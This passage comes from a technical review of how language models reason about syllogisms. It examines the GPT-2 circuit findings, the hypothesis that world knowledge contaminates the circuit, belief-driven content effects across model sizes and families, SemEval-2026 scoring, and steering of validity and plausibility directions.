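| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,200 |

Performance changes most between Small and Medium. According to the 2024 preprint, accuracy rises by 140% with letters and by 119% with words. Since Medium answers 67% of the letter prompts correctly, Small must answer only about 28%. The published version gives a single increase of 439%. If that also refers to accuracy, Small would score below 19%, because Medium can't score above 100%. Either way, Small does much worse than random guessing, so it must usually choose the middle term.

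Kim and colleagues call the jump a phase transition. The logit difference jumps as well, so the change isn't just many answers crossing the threshold at once. But Medium has about three times as many parameters as Small and twice as many layers. With no model in between, we can't tell whether performance jumps at a particular size or rises steeply but continuously.

To compare the mechanisms, they repeated both kinds of patching at each size and examined the weights of a suppression head. They found that suppression and the flow of information were similar across the sizes, except that when they replaced all the letters at once, the flow in GPT-2 Small's residual stream was the reverse of the flow in the larger models. This fits GPT-2 Small's low accuracy, because a model that usually answers B should end up with more information in favour of B than of C at the last position.

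We therefore can't learn much from GPT-2 Small about how a working circuit changes with size. The useful comparison is from Medium to XL, over which the parameter count grows about fourfold. The broad mechanism seems to persist across that range. However, the comparison relies on patching and weights, without the ablations that established necessity and sufficiency in Medium. It shows that the larger models contain similar parts, but not that a small set of heads accounts for their performance.

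Kim and colleagues also report that the contributions of the attention heads become more complex in models larger than Medium. The larger models may still use the same algorithm, since GPT-2 XL has more than three times as many heads as Medium and may spread the same steps across more of them.

### The contamination hypothesis

The hypothesis about world knowledge rests on two observations: the circuit grows more complex with model size, and GPT-2 XL scores lower on letters and higher on words. Kim and colleagues describe the influence of knowledge as "contamination" of a mechanism that would otherwise depend only on form. In GPT-2 Medium, words seemed to bring in additional heads. If a larger model uses more heads and also does relatively better with words, those heads may carry knowledge, and the model may have come to depend on it.

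The hypothesis that world knowledge recruits more heads in larger models is reasonable, but neither observation supports it strongly. The comparison of head contributions across model sizes used prompts with letters in place of words. A premise like "all A are B" has no real-world truth value, so heads that become active on these prompts can't be responding to whether the premises are true. They might respond to associations between letters, or split up a computation that fewer heads perform in Medium. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to come from prompts that use real words.

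The accuracy pattern is also ambiguous, because a model can do better with words without relying on belief. If a larger model improves on false premises as well as true ones, it is getting better at following arguments that contradict its knowledge. The relevant test of the hypothesis is whether the accuracy gap between true and false premises widens with model size.

A change in the balance between repeating the first premise and suppressing B could by itself lower the score on letters, so a lower score also does not imply that the model now relies mainly on world knowledge.

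### Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2

The published version of the paper adds three other model families, which allow a partial test of the hypothesis. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same data in the same order to study questions like the effect of size. Qwen2.5 comes from Alibaba and Llama 3.2 from Meta. The first three columns of numbers are accuracies from Kim and colleagues, and the fourth is the difference between the second and third.

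| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | True minus false | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Erratic |
| Pythia 160M | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.09 | Erratic |
| Pythia 410M | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.51 | −0.11 | Similar to GPT-2 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.43 | −0.12 | Similar to GPT-2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.70 | +0.11 | Similar to GPT-2 |
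| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | +0.06 | Suppression at the last position |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | +0.09 | Suppression at the last position |

The two smallest Pythia models have no stable mechanism and nearly always choose the middle term. This agrees with the result for GPT-2 Small that a model needs a certain capacity before the circuit appears. The number of parameters required varies between model families, since they reach high accuracy at different sizes.

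In the Qwen models, the suppression head acts at the last position, where it can directly lower the score of B as the model produces its answer. GPT-2 Medium's head 11.10 acts earlier, at C's position, so later heads have to carry its signal to the end. The difference may be one of emphasis, since GPT-2 Medium also has a head, 19.1, that suppresses B from the last position. Both Qwen sizes have the suppression head at the last position, so here the mechanism depends on model family rather than size.

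Kim and colleagues also examined a version of GPT-2 Medium that had been fine-tuned, or trained further after its original training. Its activation patterns were almost the same as the original model's. They conclude that the circuit originates in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

#### Why does the larger Pythia do so much worse?

Pythia 410M gets 89 of the 90 letter prompts right, while Pythia 1B gets only 27. The prompts aren't fully independent, because they use 15 sets of letters, each in six orders. But even if each set counted as a single observation, the drop would be far too large to be due to chance.

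Pythia 1B seems to be worse at the task overall, so this result doesn't seem to support the hypothesis, even though it resembles the drop on letters in GPT-2 XL. With words, Pythia 1B's accuracy is 9 points lower than the smaller model's on true premises and 8 points lower on false ones, though differences of this size could be chance. If stored knowledge were replacing attention to form, accuracy should hold up better on true premises than on false ones, and it doesn't.

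One possible reason for Pythia 1B's low score on letters is its shape. Pythia 410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total. Pythia 1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, or 128 in total, and its extra parameters are in wider layers. The syllogism circuit needs several steps in sequence, so a model with fewer layers and a third as many heads might carry them out less well. Pythia 1.4B would make a useful comparison because it is wider than the 410M model but has the same number of layers and heads. If it did well on letters, the 1B model's low score would probably have more to do with its shape than its size.

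This pair shows that similar activation patterns don't guarantee similar behaviour. Kim and colleagues place both models in the same group, with compatible information flow and suppression, yet the smaller model answers almost perfectly and the larger one prefers B on 70% of the prompts. Suppression may be present in both but too weak in the larger model to outweigh the copying.

#### Does the gap between true and false premises grow?

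Within each family, the gap between accuracy on true and false premises doesn't seem to grow with model size. In Pythia, it is −0.11 at 410M and −0.12 at 1B, which is no real change, and its sign is the opposite of what belief should produce. In Qwen2.5, it rises from 0.06 to 0.09, but this amounts to about three more correct answers on true premises, while accuracy on false premises stays at 0.90. Llama appears at only one size, so its gap of 0.11 can't show a trend.

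The particular words in the two sets might explain why Pythia does better with false premises, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and Qwen do better with true premises on the same prompts. Llama and Qwen were trained on trillions of tokens, against about 300 billion for Pythia, and probably contain much more world knowledge, which may have some effect on their answers. However, they also do much better than Pythia on false premises, so the extra knowledge hasn't stopped them from following the argument.

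Training appears to matter more than the number of parameters across this range. Pythia 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B are similar in size but score 0.30, 1.00 and 1.00 on letters. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M match even more closely, with the same number of layers and heads, but score 0.67 and 0.99. Comparing a small model from one family with a larger one from another could therefore show almost any relationship between size and accuracy.

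### Other explanations for the results

Ninety prompts are not many for comparing accuracies. If two accuracies are both near 50%, they need to differ by about 15 percentage points to be two standard errors apart. Of the seven gaps between true and false premises, only the one for Qwen2.5 1.5B reaches two standard errors, which it does because accuracies near 100% vary less. Ninety prompts may be enough for statistically significant patching results, as Kim and colleagues say, because patching measures a continuous change in the logits and so needs less data than comparing accuracies.

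Qwen2.5 gets every letter prompt right at both sizes, so only the logit difference could show whether its handling of logical form gets stronger or weaker with size.

Letters are also a strange baseline. They remove the influence of beliefs, but "A" is nearly always an article in ordinary English, and hardly anyone writes "All B are C" outside logic and mathematics. How well a model handles such sentences may depend on how many textbooks, papers and programs it was trained on, so a low score on letters can reflect unfamiliarity with the notation instead of difficulty with the argument. This might also help explain why Pythia 410M, whose training data includes many academic papers and much code, does better on letters than GPT-2 Medium. Invented nouns would be a more natural baseline, but most are several tokens long, so the token positions would no longer match those in the other prompts.

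With real words, the model may prefer one of the two possible endings even without the premises. For example, "humans" and "mortal" are not equally common after "all men are". One could measure this preference as the logit difference when the model is given only "Therefore, all men are", and subtract it from the logit difference for the full syllogism. The result would better measure how much the premises affect the answer.

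Kim and colleagues chose the suppression heads in the other families by hand, from their patching scores and their positions in the activation patterns, which weakens the comparison of mechanisms. The weights provide a partly independent check, since a head that lowers the score of the letters it attends to does so regardless of why it was chosen. But finding one such head doesn't show that it does most of the suppression, or that no other heads take part. The more heads a model has, the easier it is to find one that fits. A numerical cutoff like the one Kim and colleagues used for mover heads in GPT-2 Medium would make the choice less subjective.

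### Measuring knowledge in the larger models

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of any direct measure of knowledge in the larger models. GPT-2 Medium is the only model in which Kim and colleagues tested the letter circuit on words or replaced the subject. Results from one model size can show that content matters, but not whether it matters more as models grow. Kim and colleagues conclude only that world knowledge "might" contaminate the mechanism. Later work has cited the result more firmly. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) describes the contamination as shown, and itself reports belief bias in most of the models it covers.

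The natural next step would be to repeat the two tests in GPT-2 Large and XL. If the hypothesis is right, changing the subject should have a larger effect in XL than in Medium, after allowing for differences in the overall scale of the logits. A circuit found with letters in each model should also explain less of the performance on words as size increases. Both tests would need true and false premises with the same middle terms, so that word choice could not account for a difference between true and false premises. Separating harmful interference from useful knowledge would also require identifying the additional heads and checking which answer they favour. In GPT-2 Medium, the heads missing from the circuit appear to favour the correct answer.

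## Accuracy when logic and belief conflict, by model size

In most model families, the accuracy lost when logic and belief conflict shrinks with model size or shows no clear trend. If world knowledge interfered more with reasoning as models grow, this loss should grow too. The models in the previous section were too small to settle the question. The evidence comes from later studies of much larger models, which looked only at the answers and traced no circuits. A model's training and prompt seem to affect the loss more than its parameter count does.

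### The content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues, who ask models to judge complete syllogisms, sort the arguments into four groups by whether the argument is valid and whether its conclusion is plausible (true in the real world). With A for the accuracy in a group, the content effect (CE) is:

Δ_valid = A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)

Δ_invalid = A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)

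CE = ½ (Δ_valid + Δ_invalid)

Each difference compares arguments where belief favours the right answer with arguments where it favours the wrong one. CE is 1 if the model's answers depend only on plausibility and 0 if plausibility makes no difference on average. A negative value means the model does better when belief favours the wrong answer.

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gets 100% of valid arguments right when the conclusion is plausible but only 28.74% when it is implausible. On invalid arguments, it scores 93.14% when the conclusion is implausible and 80.83% when it is plausible. The differences of 71.26 and 12.31 points average 41.8 points, or a CE of 0.418.

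A general preference for one answer cancels out of this formula. A model that always answered "invalid" would score 0% on both valid groups and 100% on both invalid groups, so its CE would be 0. Such a preference can affect some of the other measures below, so we should read them differently.

### Ten models from 4 to 32 billion parameters

The test set covers all 64 pairs of premise types, filled with ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Bertolazzi and colleagues evaluated the models on 384 arguments and told them to reply only "valid" or "invalid". The four middle columns give accuracy in percent.

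| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100.0 | 28.7 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 0.418 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.0 | 32.2 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 0.361 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 87.3 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.7 | 70.1 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 0.213 |
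| Qwen3 32B | 96.0 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0.063 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 0.213 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 | 83.9 | 76.7 | 86.3 | 0.129 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.7 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 94.1 | 0.182 |

Every model has a content effect (CE), but in each family the largest model has a smaller one than the smallest model. Most of the differences within families could be due to chance. Each CE has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap between two models must be about 0.09 to equal two standard errors of the difference. Only the drop from the smaller Qwen3 models to Qwen3-32B is clearly larger than that. The broad pattern still holds when Bertolazzi and colleagues average over three prompt wordings. From smallest to largest model, the averaged CEs are 0.430, 0.376 and 0.341 for Qwen2.5 and 0.236, 0.121 and 0.201 for Gemma 3.

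The model's generation matters more than its size. Qwen2.5-32B has a CE of 0.348, while Qwen3-32B has a CE of 0.063. Going from 7 to 32 billion parameters within Qwen2.5 lowers the CE by only 0.070. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models to write out long chains of reasoning, which may help them even when the prompt asks for an immediate answer.

Qwen2.5's total changes only slightly with model size, but the mix of errors changes more. The 7B model rejects 71% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions and accepts 19% of the invalid arguments with plausible ones. The 14B model is similar, at 68% and 13%. The 32B model rejects fewer of the valid arguments (39%) but accepts more of the invalid ones (33%).

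This looks like a change in how readily the model answers "valid". About 42% of the arguments are valid, but the accuracies imply that the 7B and 14B models answer "valid" for only 34% and 30% of all arguments, and the 32B model for 44%. A model that tends not to answer "valid" will reject most invalid arguments whatever their content, so plausibility mainly affects its answers on valid ones. The 32B model seems to lack this tendency but still have most of the smaller models' bias toward plausible arguments.

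### Fewer errors leave less room for a content effect

A content effect can only appear through wrong answers, so a model with an average error rate of e over the four groups can have a CE of at most 2e. CE reaches this maximum when all the errors are on arguments where logic and belief conflict. At 98% accuracy, for example, CE can be at most 0.04.

It therefore helps to look at the share of errors that fall on conflicting arguments, as well as the size of the CE. Without a content effect, this share should be 50%, counting the four groups equally. For Qwen3, it is 75% at 4B, 89% at 8B and 90% at 14B, then 67% at 32B. Average accuracy rises from 81% to 87% between the 4B and 14B models, so the 14B model makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them agree with belief. For Gemma 3, the share goes from 78% to 74% to 86% as model size increases. Compared with the CE, these shares give more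 support to the hypothesis that knowledge interferes more in larger models, but Qwen3-32B goes against it.

Earlier work also found biases in large models. *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found content effects on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a conditional rule. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2024) studied Google's PaLM 2 models. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) reports that this study found systematic biases even in the largest of these models, including sensitivity to the order of the terms. That sensitivity is evidence that a large model can still be biased, but not that it has a content effect, because the order of the terms has nothing to do with belief.

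### Other test sets and smaller models

Among smaller models, content effects also tend to fall as size increases. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight models on syllogisms with terms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The content effect was 14.4, 7.1 and 5.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For Gemma 2, it fell from 32.4 points at 2 billion to 8.5 at 9 billion. Llama was the exception. Its content effect fell from 44.0 points at 1 billion to 17.5 at 3 billion, then rose to 30.8 at 8 billion, although the 8B model belongs to a slightly earlier release than the other two.

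These trends depend partly on the prompt. When Valentino and colleagues added four solved examples to it, Llama's content effect fell with model size (45.7, 28.1 and 20.3 points), while Gemma 2's was about the same at both sizes. However, the accuracy of the 8B Llama model dropped to 41%, which is worse than guessing.

The absolute numbers depend even more on the test. Qwen2.5-7B has a content effect of 5.4 points here and 41.8 points in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study. Its accuracy is also higher here, at 89% against 76%, so these arguments were probably easier for it. Because the content effect depends on the problems as well as the model, comparing a small model from one study with a large model from another would tell us very little about size.

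Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, multiplied accuracy by one minus the size of the content effect, so that a biased model scores lower. Their six models form three pairs, each with an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one from the same developer. The newer model scores higher every time:

- Qwen2.5-7B scores 50.8 and Qwen3-14B scores 72.3.
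- Gemma 2 9B scores 51.8 and Gemma 3 12B scores 79.4.
- Mistral-7B scores 30.2 and Ministral-14B scores 63.9.

Size and generation change together in these pairs, and the Qwen results above suggest that generation could account for much of the improvement.

### Fourteen models and the preference for "incorrect"

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* covers the widest range of sizes, from 1 to 671 billion parameters. It reports the gap in accuracy between arguments whose validity and believability agree and those where they conflict, combining results from four prompt styles and three temperatures (settings for how random the output is). The gap rises and falls across the four Llama models, from 20.8 points at 1B to 46.9 at 3B, 12.9 at 8B and 31.6 at 70B.

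Much of this variation has little to do with belief. The study labels arguments with nonsense words, such as "All blargs are zimons", as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 where they "conflict" are. A model that always answered "incorrect" would therefore have an accuracy gap of 52 points between the two groups.

Llama 3.2 3B comes close to doing this, since it recognises only 16% of the valid arguments. From the published precision and recall, we can work out how often each model accepts valid and invalid arguments, and then the gap it would have if it accepted them at the same rates but ignored believability.

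| Model | Reported gap | Gap from answer preference alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9 | 13.6 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |

The remainder is a better measure of belief's influence, and it also shows no steady trend with size. The "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-Next 80B differ mainly in how readily they accept an argument. Their gaps are 28.0 and −7.9 points, the strongest apparent effect of training in the study, but the same correction leaves remainders of −1.8 and 1.6.

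The strongest models have almost no gap. It is 0.8 points for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three get more than 99% of the arguments right, so their gaps had to be small. GPT-OSS-20B does far better than Llama 3.3 70B, although it has less than a third of the parameters. Google has not published the sizes of the two Gemini models, so their results can't show the effect of size.

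### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers reduces the content effect more reliably than making the model larger. Bertolazzi and colleagues ran the same ten models with a prompt that began "Think step by step and reason before answering". (The figures below are from their complete results, which differ slightly from the summary in the main text for two models.)

| Model | CE, immediate answer | CE, step by step | Accuracy, immediate answer (%) | Accuracy, step by step (%) |
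|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.194 | 0.003 | 80.6 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.218 | 0.014 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.213 | 0.017 | 86.5 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81.0 | 89.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.129 | −0.006 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
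| Gemma 3 27B | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3 | 97.5 |

The content effect falls in nine of the ten models. Qwen3-4B with reasoning has a much smaller content effect than Qwen2.5-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. Some of the fall reflects higher accuracy, which leaves fewer errors for belief to cause.

Qwen3-32B is the exception. Its accuracy improves, but its CE stays at about 0.06, and the share of its errors that fall on conflicting arguments rises from 67% to 87%. Qwen3 with reasoning is therefore the only series in the study whose CE rises at every step in size, from 0.003 to 0.064. The total rise is small, about two and a half standard errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues told the Qwen3 models to keep their thinking concise to save computing time, and the 32B model might have done better if it had been allowed to reason for longer.

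Models don't always reason step by step when a prompt asks them to. Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered straight away with two of the three step-by-step wordings, and Qwen3-4B did so with one of them. In the fourteen-model study, adding "Think through step by step" made no significant difference, but the prompt also required a one-word answer, which may have discouraged the models from writing out their reasoning.

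Step-by-step prompting helps some models less than others. Maraia and colleagues found that it raised the bias-penalised score of Qwen2.5-7B from 50.8 to 81.7, but that of Mistral-7B only from 30.2 to 34.3. Even when a model writes out its steps, one of them can still be based on belief rather than logic.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

One of the 2026 tasks at SemEval, a yearly series of language processing competitions, was about content effects. Entrants had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, in English or in twelve languages. In two of the four subtasks, they also had to pick out the relevant premises from a set that included irrelevant ones. The wording varies much more than in the tests above, with premises like "It is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals."

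The competition was meant to reward systems that are both accurate and unbiased. Its page describes the ranking as a simple ratio of accuracy to content effect, but the participants' papers give a gentler formula:

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Both quantities are in percentage points here. CE is the average of four absolute differences in accuracy. Two compare plausible with implausible arguments of the same validity, and the other two compare valid with invalid arguments of the same plausibility.

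#### Why the score is oversensitive

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, object that the score punishes random errors as if they were bias. The English validity test has only 191 arguments, or about 48 per group. Even a model that is equally accurate on all four groups will do slightly better on some of them by chance. Because the formula takes absolute values, these differences can't cancel out. For a model with true accuracy a and N arguments per group, Kartáč and colleagues derive an expected content effect of about:

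200 √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

An unbiased model with 98% accuracy should therefore show a content effect of about 2.3 points, which cuts its score to less than half the maximum. A single wrong answer lowers the score from 100 to about 58. Kartáč and colleagues compared the submissions on this test with simulated unbiased models and found that only four showed a content effect significantly larger than chance.

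Gemini 3 Flash's result shows how misleading the score can be. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model on its own reached 98.43% accuracy with a content effect of 2.13 points, which gave it a score of only 45.74. An unbiased model with that accuracy would be expected to show a content effect of about 2.0 points. Two of Gemini's errors looked like belief bias, because it accepted invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but others came from phrases like "a number of". The score was 100 when Gemini only rewrote each argument in a standard form with letters and fixed rules decided validity.

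#### Bias towards an answer

Comparing valid with invalid arguments causes a further problem, because it measures a preference for one answer rather than the influence of content. Akinfaderin and Diallo tested a system in which a language model extracts an argument's logical form and the formal solver Z3 decides whether it is valid. Extraction mistakes usually make a valid argument look invalid, so the system gets 50.5% of valid believable arguments and 53.9% of valid unbelievable ones right, against 98.0% and 97.2% for the corresponding invalid arguments. Believability hardly affects accuracy, and Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives a CE of about −0.02, but the competition's formula gives 26.3 points.

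The same problem may explain some puzzling results for GPT-OSS. Akinfaderin and Diallo measured content effects of 13.7 to 31.1 points for the 20B model with four different prompts, while the fourteen-model study found a gap of only 0.8 points. When Akinfaderin and Diallo's software couldn't interpret a response, they counted it as "invalid", which could raise the measured content effect. The model's accuracy was also much lower in their tests, at 66% to 79%. The 120B model had a larger content effect than the 20B model with three of the prompts and a smaller one with the fourth, but each result is based on only 200 arguments.

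The results for reasoning are also mixed. Adding written-out reasoning to the solved examples in the prompt raised the content effect from 3.8 to 10.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick and from 6.9 to 11.2 for Llama 4 Scout, but lowered it from 11.4 to 5.2 for Qwen3-32B. With 50 arguments per group, an unbiased model with 88% accuracy would show a content effect of about 5 points by chance, so changes of this size are weak evidence that reasoning increases or reduces bias.

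### Judging an argument and completing one

None of these results directly tests the syllogism circuit, because Kim and colleagues' models completed valid arguments instead of judging finished ones. A model that judges arguments also has to recognise invalid ones and answer "valid" or "invalid".

Models from the same family can score very differently on the two tasks. In Kim and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the logically correct ending for 90% of the syllogisms with false premises. In the table above, the larger Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 29% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions. The arguments also differ, since Bertolazzi and colleagues use many more logical forms, but it seems unlikely that the larger model is simply worse at following an argument. Asking a model whether an argument is valid may let belief influence the answer in another way, because people often use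 "valid" loosely to mean "true".

Step-by-step answers differ even more from what the syllogism circuit does. A model that writes out its reasoning can generate an intermediate conclusion and use it as input for later steps, while the circuit must predict the next word from the premises in a single pass through the layers.

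## How models represent validity and plausibility

Inside language models, the signal for "this argument is valid" overlaps with the signal for "this statement is true", which may be why belief affects how they judge logic. Bertolazzi and colleagues found this overlap in the activations of all ten models in the previous section's accuracy comparison, which range from 4 to 32 billion parameters. They describe no trend with size.

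### Directions and steering

Bertolazzi and colleagues had each model judge whether a syllogism is valid and, separately, whether a single statement, such as "All evergreens are pines", is true. In both tasks, they recorded the residual stream at the last position, just before the model answered.

Subtracting one class's average activation from the other's gives the two directions introduced earlier:

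v_validity = μ(valid) − μ(invalid)

v_plausibility = μ(true) − μ(false)

Each μ is the average over one class, and every layer has its own pair of directions. Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model processes a prompt. Adding v_validity should push the model towards "valid", and subtracting it towards "invalid".

The classes are based on the model's answers rather than the correct ones, so a valid argument that the model labels invalid counts towards the "invalid" average. The aim is to find what the model treats as valid, and sorting by the correct answers would mix arguments it labels valid with arguments it labels invalid.

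Bertolazzi and colleagues always steered against the model's original answer and counted how many answers flipped. Steering in early layers flipped almost none, while steering in late layers flipped nearly all of them in both tasks. A single direction is therefore enough to control either judgement.

### How much the two directions overlap

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, counting only layers where steering flipped more than 75% of the answers. A cosine of 0.64 is an angle of about 50 degrees, so the directions have a lot in common but are far from identical.

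To control for the shared answer format and vocabulary, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed directions for two other tasks with two possible answers. One task is to decide whether a term is broader or narrower than another, using the same vocabulary as the syllogisms, and the other is to decide whether a request is harmful. The cosine similarities between these directions and the validity direction were close to zero, at 0.10 to 0.13 for one task and −0.12 to −0.17 for the other.

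These controls don't rule out that the overlap reflects approval in general. Answering "valid" or "true" means approving a claim, and neither control task involves that. A task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical would help separate the two explanations.

Sorting by the model's own answers could also create some overlap. The published accuracies imply that 67% of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B accepts have plausible conclusions, against 38% of those it rejects, so the difference between the two averages will contain some plausibility however the model represents validity. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Qwen3-14B reasons step by step, the two percentages are nearly equal (48% and 53%) and the directions still overlap about as much.

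### Steering one judgement with the other direction

The next experiment added the plausibility direction while the model was judging validity, and the validity direction while it was judging truth. In some late layers, each addition flipped most of the model's judgements. The two directions point partly the same way, so adding v_plausibility also moves the activations some way along v_validity. The flipped judgements are causal evidence that this overlap affects the model's judgements.

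It is weaker evidence about how belief normally affects the judgement. The full direction is a large push, equal to the average distance between "true" and "false" answers. It also acts in late layers, where the model may already be preparing its answer, so it may affect the choice between words of approval and rejection rather than the earlier reasoning.

A truth direction can separate the examples it came from without representing truth in general. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained classifiers to separate true from false statements at every layer of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on simple facts is almost perfect on such facts from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 it systematically labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The paper also found that asking the model to assess correctness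 changes the direction. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked for a judgement in every prompt, so the overlap might be different when a model only completes a syllogism, as in the circuit studies.

### Does more overlap mean a larger content effect?

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others. Ten models, two prompting styles and three wordings give 60 combinations. They dropped the three in which a model mostly skipped the reasoning, which left 57. The fitted equation is:

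CE ≈ −0.260 + 0.557 × (cosine similarity) + 0.188 × (1 for an immediate answer, 0 for step by step)

The equation also allows each model its own baseline, but the baselines hardly differ. An increase of 0.1 in the cosine goes with a content effect (CE) about 0.056 higher. If there were no relationship, one at least this strong would appear about 1.7% of the time (p = 0.017). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the coefficient of 0.100 to 1.014, so the true increase could be almost twice as large or less than a fifth as large.

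Prompting style has a bigger influence. Switching from step-by-step to immediate answers raises the predicted content effect as much as increasing the cosine by 0.34, which is more than the cosine's full range in the two main models.

The regression doesn't include model size or accuracy, and it covers only ten separate models. Part of the relationship may also come from the sorting, because a model with a large content effect accepts mostly plausible arguments, which by itself raises the cosine.

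### Does the overlap change with size?

Bertolazzi and colleagues describe the same pattern in every model in all three families. They give averages only for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, which differ in generation as well as size. The plausibility direction transfers to validity judgements in fewer layers of Qwen3-14B than of Qwen2.5-32B, but either difference could be the reason.

Qwen3-4B is the one exception among the ten models. Steering works in fewer of its layers, and a direction from one task flips only about half of the judgements in the other. In every other model, that figure is above 75% in at least one layer. Gemma 3 4B is the same size and doesn't share this weakness, so the Qwen3-4B result is only weak evidence that validity and plausibility become more entangled as models grow. Qwen3-4B also isn't less biased despite its weaker transfer, as its content effect is about the same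 as that of the 8B and 14B models.

The directions change more clearly with size among smaller models. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) computed similar directions for how possible an event is, using eleven models from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Their sentences described events ranging from the probable to the impossible (baking a cake inside a freezer) and the inconceivable (baking one inside a sigh). In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the directions generalized much less well to new kinds of sentences. Coarse distinctions, such as inconceivable versus everything else, appeared in smaller models than fine ones, such as improbable versus impossible.

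All the models in the syllogism circuit study have fewer than 2 billion parameters. They may lack a reliable general signal for plausibility, in which case their world knowledge would have to act through associations between particular words. However, four of the six models below the threshold in Lepori and colleagues' study are versions of GPT-2, so the gap between models above and below it could be partly due to GPT-2's age.

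Truth directions also become more general in more capable models. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), classifiers trained on simple facts work better on statements joined by "and" or "or" in these models. Capability isn't the same as size, since the study ranks the 7-billion-parameter Mistral by capability between a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and a newer one with 8 billion.

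These results make the contamination hypothesis more credible in one respect, because a clearer plausibility signal could interfere more with logic. But a model with clearer signals might also separate them better, and the results for the ten larger models show no sign that interference grows.

### Removing the bias by steering

If the overlap causes the content effect, separating validity from plausibility should reduce the effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation over the validity prompts and subtracted the average over the plausibility prompts. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to one layer's activations while the model judged arguments.

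| Model | Layer | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | CE before | CE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43 | 81.62 | 82.21 | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3 14B | 26 | 86.54 | 96.70 (uncertain) | 0.213 | 0.043 |

The steering sharply reduces the content effect in both models, but Qwen2.5-32B doesn't get much better at logic. Its accuracy and content effect together imply that its error rate falls from 36% to 21% on arguments where logic and belief conflict, but rises from 1% to 14% on those where they agree.

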